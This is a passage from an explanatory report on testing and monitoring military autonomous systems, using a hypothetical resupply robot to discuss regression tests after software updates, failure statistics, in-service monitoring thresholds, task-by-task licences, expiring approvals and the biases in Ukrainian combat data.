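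The team can trace the effects of a change using the control diagram from its hazard analysis. A new camera model could affect how the robot follows the track, detects people and finds the drop point. It could also affect the safety monitor, if the monitor uses the same camera. A slower model would make the robot brake later, even though it shouldn't affect how the brakes grip, so the team should repeat the braking tests too.

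The fixed set should include every serious failure the team has found, such as the crouching dummy, the frozen camera picture and the delayed order. Intermittent failures need several runs each. The robot failed to stop for the crouching dummy in 30 per cent of trials, so it would pass a single run 70 per cent of the time even if the update had fixed nothing. Requiring nine clean runs in a row would cut that chance to about 4 per cent, but passing them would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 28 per cent. Testers should also withhold some variants from the developers, with a different uniform or a different spot on the track, in case the developers have fixed only the cases they were shown.

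The random sample is meant to catch problems that nobody expected the update to cause. Suppose the old version passed 60 other scenarios every time, and the update has caused problems in six of them. Ten scenarios chosen at random would miss all six about 32 per cent of the time, and 20 would miss them about 8 per cent of the time. The team can run all 60 in simulation and sample only for the live trials. It should not exclude scenarios that the engineers consider safe, because the sample exists to check the engineers' judgement.

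The Department of Defense expects testers to support ways of returning a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode. Testers need to rehearse restoring an earlier version because the old software may not run with a new camera. Restoring it also brings back its faults, and a robot that has been mapping the area may lose what it has recorded since the update.

### An update that leaves the average unchanged

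Suppose engineers retrain the camera software with thousands of pictures of people crouching in dust. The test team stages two kinds of encounter, 40 times each, with the old version and again with the new one:

| Encounter | Old version failed to stop | New version failed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Person crouching at night in dust | 12 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Person standing by day against a low sun | 2 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
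| Both together | 14 of 80 | 14 of 80 |

The overall success rate is 82.5 per cent for both versions, so a summary could accurately report no change. Chance is a poor explanation for the gaps in the individual rows, because if the update made no difference, a gap that large in either direction would appear in a given row only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the platoon meets each situation. If somebody crouches on the track at night in dust once in 500 deliveries, and somebody stands against a low sun once in 50, the old version would fail to stop about 16 times in 10,000 deliveries and the new one about 61 times. The new version is even worse for the platoon if its order bars deliveries at night in dust, because it then takes on the new risk without any of the benefit.

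The team should restore the old version and send the engineers the low-sun images. Using the new software only at night might also work once someone lifts the ban, but the switch at dusk would need its own tests, and a handler's experience with one version might not apply to the other. In either case, a report on an update should list both what the update fixed and what it broke. For the camera software, testers can produce both lists with little effort by running the same recorded images through the two versions.

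### Monitoring in service

Under the manual, the programme manager is responsible for setting the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. The manager needs records from the units to apply these criteria. Each delivery record should give the software version, the conditions, any help from the handler and any intervention by the safety monitor.

The number of interventions varies from month to month even when nothing has changed, so the team has to decide how large a rise to investigate. Suppose a company's robots make 100 deliveries a month and normally need three interventions. If the team investigates at six or more, it will have about one false alarm a year. If it waits for eight, it will have one about every seven years. But if the true rate doubles, a threshold of six has a 55 per cent chance of catching the rise in the first month, compared with 26 per cent for a threshold of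 eight. An unnecessary investigation is much less serious than an injury, so the lower threshold is probably better.

The comparison should be with a fixed baseline. Richard and colleagues warn that a baseline that keeps updating can hide a slow decline, because monthly counts of three, four and then five interventions may each look normal next to the month before. They also suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and periodically giving it a sample of inputs from real missions. If the copy and the fielded robot disagree, something in the robot has changed. They will still agree when both miss the same person, so somebody has to look through a sample of the images as well.

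The manual also calls for timely detection of data drift, which occurs when the inputs a system receives in service come to differ from those used in its tests. If 5 per cent of the test images were dusty and 40 per cent of this week's are, the test results may no longer apply, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) is a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon. It proposes monitoring a system's decisions with what software testers call an oracle, a standard for telling good behaviour from bad. Judging a decision can be much easier than making it, since a robot may struggle to choose a path across rough ground even though getting stuck is easy to recognise as a bad outcome. If the robot's choices increasingly conflicted with the standard,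 the force would recall it for testing.

A monitor that corrects errors should also record how often they occur. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787. Engineers had moved a check for misaligned packets of transponder data into the software that handled those packets. Nobody set a standard for that software or monitored it during testing, so the developers didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover. The resupply robot's safety monitor could similarly hide the fact that a camera is getting worse.

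The plan might tie particular events to particular tests:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the camera software | Rerun the past failures and a random sample from every approved condition |
| A workshop fits a different camera | Repeat the detection and braking tests |
| The platoon moves to new ground, or the season changes | Test the new surface and light before sending the robot alone |
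| The enemy brings in a new jammer or decoy | Repeat the lost-signal tests with a copy of it |
| Interventions pass the alert level | Find the cause in the logs, then test the affected tasks |
| The robot hits or nearly hits somebody | Stop every robot with the same software until the team has traced the cause |

The Department of Defense recommends plotting performance growth curves, which show how the rates of major failures, minor failures, loss of control and wrong decisions change over time. Programmes can use them to predict when a system will be good enough. The department cautions that most of the underlying models don't account for changes in the environment. If failures fall from eight per 100 deliveries in a muddy March to three in a dry July, the drop may be due to the weather rather than to improvements in the system.

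### Licences that widen task by task

Monitoring can also support giving the robot more tasks. Tate and colleagues compare approving an autonomous system to issuing a driving licence, which covers certain vehicles and purposes and doesn't guarantee that the driver will never crash. A force would license a system for specified missions, environments and ways of operating it, and extend the licence as evidence accumulates.

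Their example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. High wind pushes it off its path and causes errors in its speed estimate. Both problems are most dangerous near trees, buildings and utility poles. The drone would first get a licence for light wind over flat terrain. It would then get one licence for stronger wind over flat terrain, another for light wind over terrain with obstacles, and finally a general licence. This order makes sense because wind and obstacles may interact, as darkness and dust did for the resupply robot's camera.

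Licences can also depend on how closely a person controls the machine. A robot might have one licence for being steered remotely on sand and another for driving itself on gravel. If later tests show that a system that learns in service has become less dependable, the force can narrow its licence or restore the system to its original fielded state.

Tate and colleagues want data from early use to support wider licences, but the robot collects that data only in conditions its current licence allows. Five hundred successful daytime deliveries in clear air are strong evidence of how it performs in those conditions, but almost no evidence of how it would perform in dust. Experience can justify a small extension, such as a longer route over the same kind of gravel. For anything new, the team still has to run trials outside the licence, with dummies on the track and a safety operator nearby.

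The 2016 paper proposes this scheme but doesn't report a trial of it. It acknowledges that engineers had few concrete methods for combining licences for separate modules into one for a whole system. It also points out that each design change requires work both to make the change and to earn the licence again. That would be a burden for a manufacturer that updates its software every fortnight, which is a good reason to automate the regression tests.

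### Whether evidence should have an expiry date

Richard and colleagues identified 240 testing practices in 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly from the US, Britain and NATO. They counted a practice only if its source described what testers examined, when, and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. They focused on agentic AI in command and control, meaning software that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps, calling on other tools and remembering earlier work.

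One paper concludes that military testing practices rest on eight assumptions, all of which agentic AI weakens. Testers assume, for instance, that repeated trials sample a stable process, that a component's test results still hold once it is part of a larger system, and that an operator has the time and information to step in. Passing every required test may therefore not be good grounds for predicting how a system will behave in service. Testers may still be able to support narrower claims, such as that a planning assistant stays within set limits on one type of mission.

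Some uncertainty will remain after testing. Richard and colleagues recommend making a named person responsible for it and defining the conditions under which its acceptance expires, so that people keep reconsidering whether to field the system. This is less strict than putting an expiry date on every test report. For the resupply robot, the approval to drive past people might lapse when engineers retrain the camera software, when the platoon leaves gravel terrain, or after six months, whichever comes first. The brigade's safety officer would be responsible for that approval.

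An expiry date is a useful backstop because people can overlook a gradual change. The exact date is arbitrary, since the robot doesn't become more dangerous the day its approval lapses. It is therefore more sensible for expiry to prompt a review of the service records and a small set of tests, with a full retest only if those raise doubts. If an order approved ten conditions, each with 22 clean runs, repeating them all at four deliveries a day would take 55 days. Doing that twice a year would occupy the test team for nearly a third of its time.

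The review excludes rule-based software and ordinary machine learning, so applying it to robots takes some judgement. Its arguments for expiry conditions, frozen copies and measuring normal variation apply well to robots. Its advice to retest a group when a member joins does too, because robots that are safe alone may block each other or pass on a false sighting. Its methods for tracing bad information through an AI system's memory matter only for robots that store maps or plans. Robots also need mechanical checks for problems such as worn brakes and scratched lenses, which Richard and colleagues had no reason to discuss because they studied software.

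The paper's argument has limits even for command software. The paper infers the weaknesses from how agentic AI works, without testing them in the field. It also relies on public documents, which may leave out classified work and the informal habits of good test crews. It lists the most practical question, how much a system's behaviour must change before somebody retests it, as a main unresolved problem.

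### Ukraine as a source of evidence

Ukraine's armed forces use robots and drones on a scale that no test range can match. The defence ministry counted more than 9,000 missions by ground robots in March 2026. The test team that made four deliveries a day would need over six years to complete that many.

Units often report faults directly to the manufacturer, and many have workshops that make their own changes. The state also collects results through its Army of Drones Bonus scheme. Units submit video of their strikes, officials check it and award points, and the units spend the points on equipment through an online market run by Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency. Officials and manufacturers can see from these purchases which machines soldiers want.

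Ukrainian manufacturers often say they change software within days or weeks. To check this, a tester would want to know when a unit reported each fault, when the company released a fix, and when most units had installed it. Larger redesigns can take much longer. The Ghost X, which Anduril says dealt with its earlier drone's jamming problems, reached the front nearly two years after the full-scale invasion began.

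Quick software changes help soldiers but make mission results harder to interpret. If a company updates a robot every two weeks, a month's missions cover at least two versions. Combining their results could hide an update that made the robot perform worse, so each mission record needs to include the version number.

Most of this combat experience doesn't test autonomy. CNAS refers to reports of basic autonomy guiding drones in Ukraine, but Military Times notes that soldiers still steer most of the ground robots for at least part of the time. The robots' missions, which include carrying supplies and evacuating casualties, provide good evidence about mud, batteries, radio range and how long a slow vehicle survives drone attacks. They reveal little about whether software can detect a person or choose a route, because a soldier was doing that work.

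### Combat data and controlled trials

Lost machines are the largest source of bias. Suppose a unit sends out robots on 100 supply missions. Sixty come back, and their logs show 57 deliveries, a success rate of 95 per cent. The other 40 robots never return. The true rate could be anywhere from 57 per cent, if all of them were destroyed before reaching the drop point, to 97 per cent, if all of them delivered first. Reports from soldiers at the drop points can narrow that range. If they confirm that 15 of the lost robots delivered their supplies and 20 didn't, the true rate is between 72 and 77 per cent.

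The losses also distort what engineers learn about why robots fail. If jamming makes robots stop in the open, where drones destroy them, few logs of jamming will reach the manufacturer. Engineers who retrain the software on the surviving logs will then prepare it for the easier missions. Short status messages sent by radio throughout the trip would save some of the missing information, but jamming may block them, and they could reveal the robot's position.

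Other failures never enter the record. If a robot won't start in the morning, its unit may not count that as a mission, and a tired crew has little reason to write up a delivery it abandoned. Rewards for strikes confirmed on video give units more reason to save footage of hits than of misses. Units can reduce this bias by logging each mission when they assign it, before anybody knows the result.

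Crews also choose where to send their robots. If they use trucks on quiet roads and robots under fire, the robots will look less reliable than the trucks even if they would do better on the same route. Saving the robots for easy trips will make them look better than they are. A controlled trial avoids this because the test team assigns the routes. The team can also hold the software fixed, repeat a failure and work out the cause. However, a trial on a range only tests the robots against tactics that the people playing the enemy think of.

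Combat reports are most useful for finding failures and judging which conditions matter, while trials are better for measuring failure rates. Suppose three units report that their robots stop beside burned-out vehicles. The test team can put a wreck on the range, run the robot past it 20 times by day and 20 times by night, and use the logs to check whether the camera software is misclassifying the wreck as a person. Once engineers have a solution, the team adds the wreck test to a fixed set of tests based on past failures, which every later version must pass.
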